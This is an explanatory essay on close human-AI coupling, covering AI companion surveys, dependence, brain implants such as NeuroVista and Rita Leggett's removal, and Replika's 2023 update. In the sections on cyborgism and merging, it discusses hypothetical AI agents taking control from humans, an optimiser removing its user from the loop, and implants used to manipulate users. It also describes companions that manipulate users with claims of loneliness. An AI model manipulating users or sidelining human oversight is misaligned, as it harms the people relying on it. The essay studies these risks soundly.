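# Close Coupling of Humans and AI: Its Effects on Autonomy, Manipulation and Dependence

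## What close coupling means and why its effects are disputed

Close coupling is a relationship between a person and an AI system in which each shapes the other over time. The person's requests, habits and confidences alter what the system produces, and the system's answers and actions alter what the person believes, feels and does. It takes different forms, such as a teenager talking to a chatbot every night, an office worker whose software answers her email, or a paralysed patient whose implant turns brain signals into cursor movements. Some writers expect this closeness to keep humans in control of increasingly capable machines, while others expect it to make people dependent and easy to manipulate. They disagree about how it affects a person's own judgement, and whether the effect depends on the kind of closeness or on who runs the machine.

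Many people already live with milder forms of close coupling. In November 2026 the polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 82% had used AI to look up information, 68% had asked it for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the young Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. In most countries, the most common rating was a middling one.

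About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, which means that at least three quarters of the companion users did too. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup could not tell whether loneliness had led them to use AI, whether the AI had affected their social lives, or whether something else had caused both the loneliness and the AI use.

The picture is similar among adults, though more have tried AI for companionship or support than use it regularly. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues questioned 2,028 UK adults before a trial of chatbot use. A third had turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of them used a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only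 5% used a product built for companionship.

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) gives a higher figure for such products. In its December 2025 survey, 20% of 2,002 UK adults had tried one at least once. Nearly a third of those had done so only once or twice, and about 1.5% of the whole sample were daily users. Enock and Margetts also recruited online, and 89% of their respondents rated their digital skills as good or very good, so the true share may be lower. In the United States, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) reported that 27% of internet-using adults interact socially with AI.

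### Five strands of coupling

Five strands of coupling capture more of the difference between the teenager and the office worker than a single scale does. Both are close to an AI system, but they have almost nothing else in common. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, presents coupling as two circles, one for the self and one for the AI, whose overlap grows from "separated" to "merged". This picture is handy, but it doesn't distinguish the two users.

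Frequency of contact is how often the person and the system interact. It is high for a commuter who opens a chatbot on the bus every morning. Memory of the user is what the system keeps from one conversation to the next, as when an assistant suggests recipes without meat because the user mentioned months ago that she is vegetarian. An emotional bond exists when, for example, a person says goodnight to an AI companion (a chatbot used for friendship, romance or emotional support) and feels sad when the conversation ends. Delegated action is what the system does on the person's behalf. The typical case is a personal agent, which works through the user's own accounts and might book a dentist's appointment and pay for it. Bodily integration ranges from a hearing aid that uses machine learning to pick speech out of noise to a brain-computer interface, a device that reads from or writes to the brain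 and exchanges signals with a computer.

These strands can vary independently. Someone who takes a driverless taxi delegates a great deal without feeling any attachment to the car. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, point out that such a taxi would be useless if the rider had to specify every action, and that it must make split-second decisions with no time to consult anyone. Conversely, someone may confide in an AI companion every night but never let it send an email.

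Survey data support this. Of the people in Enock and Margetts's sample who used AI at least weekly, 64% very often gave it practical tasks such as writing text or looking up facts, while 31% sought personal and emotional support from it at least occasionally. Demographic patterns also differed between the two uses. People with a university degree had 86% higher odds of practical use but showed no detectable difference in emotional use. Men had about a third lower odds than other respondents of seeking emotional support but were, if anything, more likely to use AI for practical tasks.

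Engineers can also separate the strands. In their trials, Kirk and colleagues had some participants talk to a chatbot once and others every weekday for four weeks. They also varied whether the model could draw on earlier chats, whether the conversation was personal or about British policy debates, and how strongly the model sought a relationship. A company that builds an assistant can likewise decide separately whether to give it memory, warmth and access to the user's accounts.

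### Autonomy, manipulation, reliance and dependence

Writers on AI use "autonomy" in two senses that are easy to confuse. Chai and Railton treat it as one of several dimensions of agency, and call a system autonomous to the extent that it represents the world, plans, decides and learns without outside control. More autonomy for the machine in this sense means less control for the human. In the second sense, autonomy is a person's ability to form beliefs and values by their own reasoning and to act on them. The taxi rider gives up control of the route but keeps this second kind of autonomy, because she chose the destination for her own reasons.

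She would lose some autonomy if the car persuaded her to change her destination by playing on her fears. That would be manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning instead of informing it. A change of mind does not prove manipulation. An assistant that tells its user the last train leaves in ten minutes may get her to end the conversation, but it does so by giving her a reason she can check. If an AI companion says it will be lonely when she logs off, she may stay out of sympathy, because of a claim about its feelings that she cannot check.

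Reliance means using an AI system for something, sensibly or not. Dependence is reliance that a person cannot give up without distress or loss of function, or that persists although it no longer benefits them. An accountant who can no longer close the books without her AI assistant depends on it, even if she doesn't like it. For emotional dependence, Kirk and colleagues draw on a distinction in psychology between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together. Dependence can develop when people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less, as happens severely with gambling and more mildly with smartphones.

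Much reliance on AI does not go that far. In May 2026, the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Of these, 36% said they would not miss it at all if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 40% said they would miss it a bit and 24% said they would miss it a lot. These are predictions, and people may misjudge how they would react.

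Service outages offer some evidence of strong dependence on AI. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that when the companion app Character.AI went down, negative posts spiked in an online forum for its users, and some users described symptoms of withdrawal. The episode shows that such dependence exists but not how common it is, because people who join a forum about a companion app are presumably among its keenest users.

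### Cooperative AI as a model of closeness without merger

People who hope for good results from close coupling can draw on a research programme called cooperative AI. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed it as the study of how individuals, human or machine, can improve their joint welfare. Research in the programme takes the parties' basic preferences as given and examines how they can do better together than apart. In one of the paper's examples, a driver needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another driver is willing to make room if the first commits to moving on rather than staying in the second driver's lane. Both can benefit without changing their destinations.

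Such bargains require that the parties understand each other's beliefs and aims, communicate, make credible commitments, and have institutions such as norms or contracts to rely on. Opportunities for them are common. Cooperation is impossible only when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Game theorists sort two-player games with two choices each into 144 types by how the players rank the outcomes, and Dafoe and colleagues note that the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

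A person with her own assistant doesn't fit easily into this scheme, as its proposers acknowledge. They distinguish "horizontal" problems, between parties who all count, from "vertical" ones, in which a human's wishes take priority over a machine's. Making a machine pursue what the human intends is the aim of alignment research, which they leave largely outside their programme. Where alignment succeeds, human and machine have purely common interests, which is an edge case in the scheme. But most chatbots belong to a company with interests of its own, for instance in how long the user stays or what she buys. Once the company is included, the relationship is among the broad middle range of cases that cooperative AI was meant to cover, where interests partly agree and partly conflict.

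Cooperation of this kind requires two parties. It also benefits from independent judgement, meaning that each party, human or AI, forms its own view without simply adopting the other's, because a second opinion that merely repeats the first adds little. Proposals to merge humans with AI instead aim to remove the separation between them, so that no second party remains whose interests could diverge.

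### Two hypotheses about closeness

The hopeful hypothesis is that close coupling keeps a person in control of an AI system because she stays involved. On this account, frequent contact and memory give the system detailed knowledge of what she wants, including much that she would never think to put into an instruction, so it makes fewer mistakes about her wishes. Because she uses it every day, she sees what it does and corrects the remaining mistakes, and her corrections further improve its knowledge of what she wants.

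A commentary in *Nature* by Dafoe, Kate Larson and others lends support to the early links. According to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's summary, *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), AI assistants and recommendation algorithms interact with billions of people but understand them poorly, and they need social understanding to be of real benefit. The later links look weaker. Much of the appeal of delegating a task is being able to stop watching it, so delegation, the strand of coupling that saves the most effort, is also the most likely to end the person's involvement.

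The pessimistic hypothesis has several branches, all of which start from the same intimate knowledge. Knowing a person well gives others leverage over her. Dafoe and colleagues concede that two skills in their own programme, understanding someone's weaknesses and sending messages that others take for honest, help a party that wants to coerce as much as one that wants to cooperate. Companion users reveal a good deal about themselves. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's survey, 39% said they occasionally tell AI things they would not tell other people.

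Habit can also make a person dependent, even when no one intends harm. When she hands over decisions, she gets less practice at making them, and after some months she may be less able to tell good advice from bad, which gives her a reason to hand over more. Leaving also becomes harder because the system holds her history, runs her errands and perhaps comforts her. A provider who knows that she will not leave has less reason to treat her well.

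Dafoe and colleagues answer the worry about leverage by arguing that when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperation add up. But they make this argument about large, broadly distributed improvements, and the improvement is lopsided between a user and a company's model. The model may have thousands of the user's messages to draw on, while she knows almost nothing about what the company rewards or how it trained the model.

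Both chains start from an AI system that knows its user well, so evidence of such knowledge doesn't favour either one. Both can also occur in the same person, who may get a better-run calendar and a weaker memory for her own commitments. The chains differ later, in what others do with the knowledge and what the person can still do for herself. Two questions help distinguish them in any particular case.

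One factor is who controls the AI's side of the relationship. Usually a company decides what the system remembers, how warm it sounds and when it changes. A hospital or an employer could also have that control, as could the user if the model runs on their own computer. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds, in which they could see one another's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues warn that this mismatch distorts incentives, because those who could reduce the risks are not those who bear them. The ratings are opinions about AI risk in general, but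 the same mismatch exists in companion apps, where the company can change the companion overnight and the user bears the consequences.

The other question is whether the person can leave. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that skill at "cheap talk", messages that are free to send and not binding, probably favours cooperation, because a listener can ignore a channel that does not benefit her. She loses that protection if she cannot stop listening. In a June 2026 King's College London survey of 2,055 UK adults, 42% said they deliberately limit their use of AI, but 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to it even if they wanted to.

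Leaving one particular system is different from avoiding AI altogether, and its difficulty depends on the strand. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can just delete the app. Someone who gives up an AI companion may grieve, and someone who dismisses a personal agent has to take back many small tasks and remember how to do them. Removing an implant may require a surgeon.

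## Proposals to join humans and machines, and one implant that did

The hope that people and computers might think together is older than the personal computer. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist Licklider (1960) modeled such a partnership on the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, whose larvae depend on the tree for food. Licklider wanted brains and computers to work together just as closely, with each doing what the other did badly.

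Licklider began his case with his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did while he was supposedly thinking, and found that he spent about 85% of the time getting ready to think. He looked things up, plotted graphs and spent hours converting other people's measurements into comparable form. Once that was done, he saw the answer in seconds. He also noticed that he chose what to work on largely by whether the clerical work was feasible. A computer that took over the plotting would therefore have made him freer as well as faster, because he could have chosen problems on their merits. The evidence is one man's record of his own work, and Licklider said he hoped he was not typical but feared he was.

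In the partnership he imagined, people would set the goals, propose hypotheses, judge the results and handle events too rare to have been programmed for. The computer would retrieve information, turn a hypothesis into a model, test it and expose flaws in the person's reasoning. All this had to happen at the speed of conversation, because a commander who explained a battle to a programmer and waited a week for the answer would lose the battle before it arrived.

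Licklider did not count every human-machine system as a symbiosis. In some of the large control systems of his day, the machine ran the operation and the staff did whatever jobs engineers had failed to automate, so people helped the machine more than it helped them. He did not explain what would keep a symbiosis from turning into such a system, and he did not expect the symbiosis to last forever. He expected people to supply the goals "at least in the early years" and thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most kinds of thinking in the end. A study group working for the US Air Force had guessed that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider thought this left about 15 years to use the partnership, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

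Licklider also expected that the person's and the computer's contributions would sometimes be impossible to separate, for instance when the computer recommended the course of action the person already favoured. He saw this as a complication for anyone analysing the system, but it matters more to the user, who wants to know whether she has received a second opinion. A computer in 1960 had no information about her hunch, so its agreement was some independent support for it. A chatbot with access to months of her messages may agree because the hunch was in them.

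### Where the mind stops

In Licklider's proposal, human and machine remained dissimilar partners. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers questioned whether there was always a boundary between the two. In their best-known example, Inga remembers the address of a museum she wants to visit, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argued that if something outside the head does a job we would call remembering if it happened inside, we should call it remembering there too. On this view, known as the extended mind thesis, Otto knew the address before he opened the notebook, and the notebook is literally part of his mind.

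Only some tools qualify as part of a person's mind. *Enacting Media*, a paper on media and cognition, lists reliability, trustworthiness and accessibility among the conditions. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* considers permanent brain implants prime candidates because they are close to a person's other mental processes and can interact with them continuously.

Clark applied the thesis to generative AI in 2025, arguing that people have always thought partly through their tools. An assistant on a phone is about as accessible as Otto's notebook, and many people trust it. But Otto wrote every entry himself, and the entries stay the same from day to day. A chatbot produces sentences its user has never seen, and the company behind it can change the model without asking her.

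In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined the term "midtended" for cognition that falls between creation a person directs from within and the extension of her thinking into outside objects. For example, someone who means to write a curt refusal may keep a friendly closing paragraph that her email program suggests. She approved the friendliness, but it wasn't her idea, and an hour later she may not remember that the program suggested it.

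Even an extended mind needs someone or something to direct it. In his earlier writing, Clark treated the human organism, and especially the brain, as the core and most active part of the whole. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* disputes this and suggests that computer networks could have their own cognition, which people extend, much as staff served Licklider's control systems. The thesis about Otto cannot settle which view is right, because it concerns where thinking takes place rather than what directs it. A system could meet every condition for being part of a woman's mind and still belong to a company whose interests differ from hers.

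### Steering a text predictor

A group of AI safety researchers tried to specify a form of coupling in which the human does all the directing. *Cyborgism*, a 2023 post by Nicholas Kees with an appendix by the pseudonymous researcher janus, responded to OpenAI's plan to have automated research assistants do much of the work of alignment while humans supervised. Kees thought this would speed up the arrival of the systems that alignment researchers feared.

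His argument starts from the difference between a base model and an agent. A base model is a language model trained only to predict how a text continues. It will continue a physics lecture or a ghost story, whichever it is given, without pushing the text towards an outcome of its own. An agent chooses its actions to reach a goal.

Base models made poor agents because they did not pursue goals, lost track of context in long documents, lacked basic facts about their situation such as the date, and produced wildly varying output. An engineer who wanted a research assistant would naturally try to fix these faults. But Kees saw the fixes as the missing parts of a powerful autonomous agent, which he expected would sooner or later take control of the future from humans. The assistants would also become really useful only shortly before they became dangerous, leaving researchers little time to benefit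 from them.

He thought that restricting the system to following orders or answering questions would not help much. To answer hard questions well, a model must break them into parts, keep track of a long chain of reasoning and know a good deal about the present state of the world, and an agent needs the same skills. Another drawback of further training, such as rewarding answers that human raters like, was that it narrowed the range of things a model could produce and filtered everything through preferences that the user could not inspect.

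So Kees proposed leaving the base model as it was and having a person supply what it lacked: the goal, the memory of where the work is heading and the knowledge of what is true. The model's faults then become useful. Because it has no stake in any conclusion, it will follow any line of thought, and because it retains nothing outside the current text, it can start afresh where a human would be stuck. Erratic output can embarrass the maker of a product, but a researcher can discard the bad ideas and may still benefit from an occasional good one.

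Kees's main example of a suitable tool was Loom, a program that displays text as a branching tree. The user asks for several continuations of a paragraph, reads them, discards those that have gone wrong and lets the model continue from the most promising one. He compared prompting to rolling a ball over uneven ground, where each bounce obeys the laws of physics but the ball's position becomes harder to predict the farther it rolls. Frequent pruning keeps the rolls short and teaches the user how the model behaves, which helps her prompt it more accurately. The pair was a "cyborg" in his sense because human preferences alone coordinated the thinking, however much of the text came from the machine.

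He also sketched a much closer union, which he warned was extremely speculative. Engineers might tune a personal model to each user, feed it recordings of the user's brain activity and let people share their models with one another.

The post acknowledged that the plan might not work, since most of the evidence was anecdotal. The appendix, for instance, is janus's account of a private way of working that grew out of spending hours a day with GPT-3 in a text adventure game. Tools that helped alignment researchers might also help people who were making AI more powerful, which Kees considered the plan's weakest point. The tools would be hardest to keep secret if they worked well, because everyone would want them.

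The remaining danger was that usefulness and agency tend to grow together. Kees gave the example of a missile designer, who can improve the shape and the sights only so far, because wind still throws the missile off course. A computer that corrects the course in flight solves the problem, but it also takes over a little of the aiming. Users of a tool like Loom would face a similar temptation to hand over control, because records of how skilled people steered a model are good training data for a model that steers itself.

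Leading AI companies now do what Kees warned against and train their models to carry out long tasks alone. The four faults no longer prevent useful independent work. This removes one reason for cyborgism, that a skilled operator with a bare text predictor would get more done than a clumsy agent. It also ends the hope of getting as much help as possible before capable agents arrived. A researcher who insisted on steering a base model paragraph by paragraph today would give up most of what AI can do for her.

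The argument about hidden preferences has held up better. Kees warned that an agent brings its own preferences into the work, where they affect the result at many points the user never sees. The more she delegates, the more of the work this applies to. She can still use the method by asking an agent for several drafts, discarding some and redirecting the rest, but the agent's preferences will have shaped all of them. Cyborgism is now more useful as a way to check who is directing the work than as a plan for keeping the user in charge.

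### Merging with a stronger machine

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has argued that people must merge with AI or become irrelevant. Tim Urban set out Musk's reasoning in a 2017 article, which niplav's *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* quotes and examines. People say "I'm hungry", although hunger comes from an older part of the brain than the one that does most of the reasoning. Musk expects AI to become another layer that belongs to the person in the same way. When it solves a problem for people, they will say that they solved it, and when it disagrees with them, the disagreement will feel like their own indecision. If that happened, people could not fall behind AI, because its abilities would be theirs.

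But feeling that a thought is your own doesn't show where it came from. Someone who reads an advertisement can at least recognise it as one. If a conclusion comes through an implant and feels like her own insight, she loses the most ordinary reason for checking it, and she could be manipulated without feeling any difference from her usual thinking.

niplav, a pseudonymous writer on AI safety, objects that the comparison with hunger breaks down at the crucial point. The older parts of the brain are not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. (An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever actions best achieve some goal.) A powerful AI might be one, and a cable between it and a person gives it no reason to adopt her goals. If she can override its decisions, she stands in the way of whatever it is pursuing, and it has an incentive to remove her from the loop.

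The connection would also make manipulation easier. People have long experience of resisting lies and flattery, but evolution did not prepare the brain for an opponent that can write directly to its neurons. If the AI already shared the person's goals, these dangers would be smaller, but the safety would come from the shared goals rather than the merger.

A less alarming objection is that a merger would delay human irrelevance but not prevent it. A person at a keyboard can already approve or reject an AI's plan, study its inner workings and correct its mistakes. An implant might let her do these things faster, but if it doubles her speed and the AI then also becomes twice as fast, she is no better able to keep up than before. Once the AI surpasses her at most of the work, waiting for her slows the pair down, and rivals who leave humans out will tend to win.

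Defenders have several replies, many of which niplav collects. The simplest is to let the implant read from the user's brain but never write to it. That rules out direct takeover, but the system would still learn a great deal about her psychology, and she could not receive answers through the implant. Other proposals give her a specific role. The AI could use her brain signals to learn how desirable she finds each possible outcome, she could follow its reasoning in real time and stop suspicious plans, or she could do the long-term planning while the machine handled the short term. These roles would improve supervision, but each works only if the AI's makers have built it to accept her part, and merging was supposed to solve the problem of building such an AI.

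Another reply is that the objection assumes an AI that relentlessly maximises something. niplav states this assumption, and the base models that Kees wanted to use do not fit it well. It is unclear how well today's agents fit it, but training a model to complete tasks makes it more like an optimiser, so this reply is weaker than it was. After collecting the arguments, niplav valued research on implants about one and a half times as highly as before, but still preferred work on understanding AI systems from the inside, mainly because implants seemed to offer only a fixed gain in speed without clearly changing how people interact with AI. niplav had also found no written account of how merging would make AI safe.

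### A seizure warning inside the head

Patients have lived with much simpler devices than the one Musk describes. The first trial of an implant that used AI to warn people of epileptic seizures began recruiting in Australia around 2010. NeuroVista made the device, and surgeons in Melbourne implanted it in 15 people with epilepsy that drugs had failed to control. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues later interviewed six of them for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017).

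Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity and sent the signals through leads in the neck to a unit under the collarbone. After a period of recording, the researchers fitted an algorithm to each patient's brain patterns. The system then looked for activity that tended to precede a seizure and sent its forecasts to a handheld device, which alerted the patient with lights and sounds. She could then take medicine, lie down or go home.

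Of the five strands, this case involved constant contact, deep bodily integration and a detailed model of one person, but hardly any delegated action, because the implant forecast seizures and left the response to her. Other implants respond automatically. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes a patient with severe depression whose device reads her brain activity and stimulates certain regions whenever that activity crosses a threshold, without any decision from her.

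Four of the six NeuroVista patients told Gilbert and colleagues they felt more confident or more in control. One took up activities such as cricket and said the device had given them confidence without changing who they were. Another patient ignored the signals and carried on as before.

Patient 3 had a very different experience. She had coped with epilepsy since the age of 16 partly by pretending that it did not exist. The warnings were meant to help her plan, but the device seemed to her to be always beeping and always red, and it reminded her all day of an illness she had not seen as part of herself. It made her feel sick all the time instead of only during seizures. She said she had no control over what she was going to do, and she became depressed again.

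Patient 6 had always hated her epilepsy, which had brought her anguish and teasing. At first the device felt alien, but she came to compare it to a teddy bear that stayed near her at night. She said that eventually "it became me" and that "with this device I found myself". She could bake and bathe safely, sleep better, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen next.

The contrast suggests that a warning's effect on someone depends on how she saw her illness beforehand. Gilbert and colleagues therefore suggested that doctors might be justified in declining to implant such devices in patients who already struggle with their self-image in relation to their illness, at least until more is known. They also recommended preparing all patients and their families for possible changes in how they see themselves. In an earlier study of 17 people with deep brain stimulators, Gilbert's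 group had found that those who felt most alienated by their illness before surgery felt most estranged from themselves after it.

But six interviews cannot show how common any of these reactions is. Nine of the 15 patients did not take part, and the six who did may have had unusually strong feelings. Four out of six therefore cannot be read as a success rate, and a single case of depression, in a patient with a history of it, does not establish that the implant was the cause. Gilbert and colleagues themselves say that the findings do not generalise to a larger population.

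In the interviews, people also described how much control they felt, which can differ from how much they had. Patient 6 said that nothing could stop her. The researchers classed this remark as a distorted perception of her own capacities, though they considered the change in her largely restorative.

### Removal against the patient's wishes

Later accounts of Rita Leggett contain the same phrases as Patient 6's interview, so the two are almost certainly the same person. According to the Miami Herald's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life*, she had severe epilepsy from the age of three and was 49 when the researchers recruited her. She rarely left the house. A magazine profile, *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?*, describes an alert that came while she was at the hairdresser and gave her time to get home and safely into bed. She told the profile's writer, "We became one."

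Before the operation she had about three seizures a month. With the implant, she took a dose of the anti-seizure drug clonazepam whenever the device warned her, and she had no seizures during the two-year trial. So her sense of control had a basis in fact. She relied heavily on the device, which was reasonable because it gave her accurate information she could not have got on her own.

But NeuroVista could not persuade investors to back a product that required brain surgery. It ran out of money and ended the trial. The implant's battery was also designed to last only three years. Leggett tried to buy her device, and her husband was prepared to take out a second mortgage to pay for it, but they failed. She was the last participant to have the implant removed. Her seizures returned. She grieved for her independence, and years later, at 62, she still described the device as a lost part of herself.

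By the definition used here, Leggett was dependent on the implant, since she could not give it up without distress and loss of function. Her case is a useful one against treating dependence as proof of a bad relationship, since someone who needs insulin is dependent too. Leggett was hurt because she needed a device whose continued existence depended on a company that could go bankrupt. The usual worry is that a person cannot get away from a system, but Leggett wanted to keep hers and the company stopped supporting it. Users of chatbot companions have since met a milder form of the same problem.

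Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed one participant over six years. They reported lasting, traumatic harm after the removal of her implant and called the case potential evidence that a patient's rights had been infringed. They argued that the implant had given her new abilities and that its removal robbed her of them. According to the Miami Herald, they appealed to the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects physical and mental integrity. The charter does not apply in Australia, so their appeal is better read as an argument about what the law should protect than as a finding that anyone broke it. Ienca compared removing such a device without consent to removing an organ.

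Leggett agreed to the removal, but Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Expanding the mind and rights of patients with implantable BCIs*, explain why her agreement meant little and the removal can still be called forced. An implant needs new batteries, recalibration and software updates, and the law does not oblige a sponsor to provide them unless the trial agreement says so. If she had refused the operation, she would have been left with an unsupported implant in her head, at some risk to her health. In their view, the removal violated her cognitive liberty, meaning control over her own mental processes, along with her rights to mental integrity and to psychological continuity, which protects a person's sense of being the same self over time.

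Cassinadri and Ienca reach this conclusion about rights whether or not one accepts Clark and Chalmers's extended mind thesis. If the implant was part of Leggett's mind, as the thesis allows, then removing it took away a component of her self. If her mind was confined to her brain, she still lost something that her abilities and sense of identity depended on. Accepting the thesis changes how one describes the harm and perhaps how grave it seems.

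Psychological continuity is the hardest of these rights to apply. When Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed it in 2017, in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, one of their main worries was that brain stimulation might alter someone's personality. Leggett's defenders use the right to argue for keeping her implant, although she said the implant had changed who she was. Continuity with the person she was at 49, before the surgery, would have counted against implanting it. Favouring her later self needs a further reason, and the obvious candidate is that she preferred that self and was well placed to compare the two.

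Critics doubt that new rights are necessary. The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz has argued that existing rights to privacy, bodily integrity and freedom of thought already cover the main threats. Whether or not new rights are needed, the evidence is narrow, because the ethicists' papers repeatedly discuss Leggett and several share an author.

*Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications on the removal of neural implants, only seven of which concerned brain-computer interfaces. Medical complications such as infection were given as a reason for removal in 83% of the 100 publications, while six reported removals linked to changes in thinking or behaviour and seven discussed identity. Most of the studies that raised psychological effects had not assessed patients thoroughly before implantation,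 so it is difficult to know which effects the device or its removal caused.

The evidence for physical dependence is firmer. In a few people with Parkinson's disease, removing a deep brain stimulator caused a crisis that required intensive care.

### Consenting before and after

Leggett had agreed to the trial, and participants in such trials commonly sign a form saying the device will be removed at the end. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, ask how much weight that signature should carry later. Their question has become more pressing because in March 2026 China approved an implanted brain-computer interface for routine clinical use, which they describe as a world first. The device, NEO, helps people with paralysed limbs control a robotic hand or arm.

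Zhao and Lin judge a patient's consent on the day she signed separately from whether her agreement to the device's removal still binds her two years later, although a single consent form covers both. She may have understood and freely accepted the operation, its risks and the planned removal, but she could not have known what living with the device would be like. In an interview study they cite, a user of a robotic arm said that after two days of training she stopped saying that she had moved the robotic arm and began to say "I moved my arm". A patient who agreed in advance to give back a piece of equipment may likewise find later that she is giving up part of how she acts.

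Many experiences, such as having a child or a serious illness, change people in ways they could not foresee. Zhao and Lin accept this and do not claim that every such change cancels earlier promises. Their argument applies where a device exchanges signals directly with the brain, the patient has come to depend on it, she experiences it as part of herself, and removing it would take away an ability to act.

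People are allowed to bind their future selves, as when they write instructions for their medical care in case they lose the capacity to decide. But doctors do not normally enforce such instructions against a competent patient who has changed her mind, and a change of mind is not evidence that she has lost that capacity. Zhao and Lin think that a participant with an implant deserves the same treatment.

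They propose that researchers ask again when the patient has mastered the device, when she reports that it has changed her daily life, as the trial nears its end, and whenever she says that she wants to keep the device or have it removed. Leaving the study should not automatically mean having it removed. If a patient has come to experience the implant as part of herself, wants to keep it and can do so safely, and someone can maintain it, keeping it should be the default. Current arrangements can favor removal. The Chinese province of Hubei, for example, has set a reimbursable price of 3,139 yuan for removing an implant but has no corresponding scheme for leaving one in.

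Zhao and Lin also describe the risks of keeping the device by default. Infection and electrode movement become more likely over time, an old implant may rule out a better one, and a patient's sense of self may come to depend on the machine to an unhealthy degree. This last risk is hard to reconcile with the rest of their proposal, because the same attachment that strengthens the patient's claim to keep the device could also count as a symptom. They leave the decision in such cases to a review that includes an independent assessment of the patient's state of mind.

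Asking Leggett again would have helped her only if someone could have acted on her answer. Before a patient keeps a device, Zhao and Lin want a realistic plan for batteries, software and medical monitoring, with a named party responsible for each. NeuroVista had lost its investors, and no one else had agreed to maintain the device. A manufacturer or research sponsor could arrange maintenance before the first operation, for instance by setting aside money for the years after a trial.

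## When a company changes or withdraws a companion

A company can change a chatbot companion with just a software update, whereas removing an implant requires surgery. The companion runs on the company's computers, so an update can reach every user at once. Three cases of companies changing or withdrawing companions are well documented. The first, in 2023, resulted from a regulator's order, the second from a product upgrade, and the third from a bankruptcy. In all three, people talked to the system often, it kept some record of earlier conversations, many users had formed an emotional bond with it, and a company controlled the AI's side of the relationship.

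### Replika removes erotic roleplay

Replika is an app that gives each user one companion, which can act as a friend, mentor, partner or spouse. On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The app's maker, Luka, had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual revenue. Luka tightened its age checks and also removed erotic roleplay, a feature for paying subscribers, worldwide and without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now said "let's change the subject". The reaction on Reddit was so strong that moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. Seven weeks later Luka let people who had signed up before February return to the old version.

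*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies of users' bonds with AI companions and what happens when a company disturbs them. In the first, 101 Replika users recruited on Reddit rated eight relationships, from a stranger to a close family member, for closeness, support and satisfaction. They rated their Replika above a close friend and below only the family member. They also felt about as close to apps and brands as to colleagues and acquaintances, so they may be more solitary than most people.

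The second study asked 120 users to imagine that various things had ceased to exist. Expected mourning for Replika averaged 64 on a 100-point scale, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. Replika also ranked above the user's favourite app, car, voice assistant and game character. The researchers asked about disappointment separately, in case the answers about mourning reflected ordinary annoyance. Replika and the favourite app tied at about 75 on that measure, so users would apparently be just as disappointed to lose the app but would mourn it less. These were forecasts, though, from people who followed the company's official forum or chat channel.

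The third study covers 12,793 posts made in January and February 2023, before and after the change, in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Software sorted the posts by tone. Before the change, the forums had about 23 negative and 24 positive posts a day, and afterwards they had 141 negative and 60 positive. Because people were posting four times as much in total, the share of negative posts is more informative. It rose by about 11 percentage points. That share had barely moved over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell slightly around another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates can easily explain the rise.

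Two of the researchers then read 100 of the posts that the software had labelled sad. They found explicit sadness in 65, and in 40 the writer was mourning the complete loss of their Replika. Posts containing phrases that suggest mental health problems, such as "I feel alone", rose from 4 to 63. Their share of all posts grew fivefold but stayed below one in 150. Posts that mentioned a refund rose from 3 to 321.

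Forum posts cannot establish cause, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, 320 users of various companion apps imagined an update. Those whose imagined companion turned cold and lost interest in them had an average mourning score of 51, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. When the company offered a way back to the old version, the score for a companion that turned cold fell to 39. The same offer raised the score for an unchanged companion from 8 to 16, perhaps because it made people suspect a hidden difference. The results fit the researchers' explanation that people mourn when they feel the original companion no longer exists.

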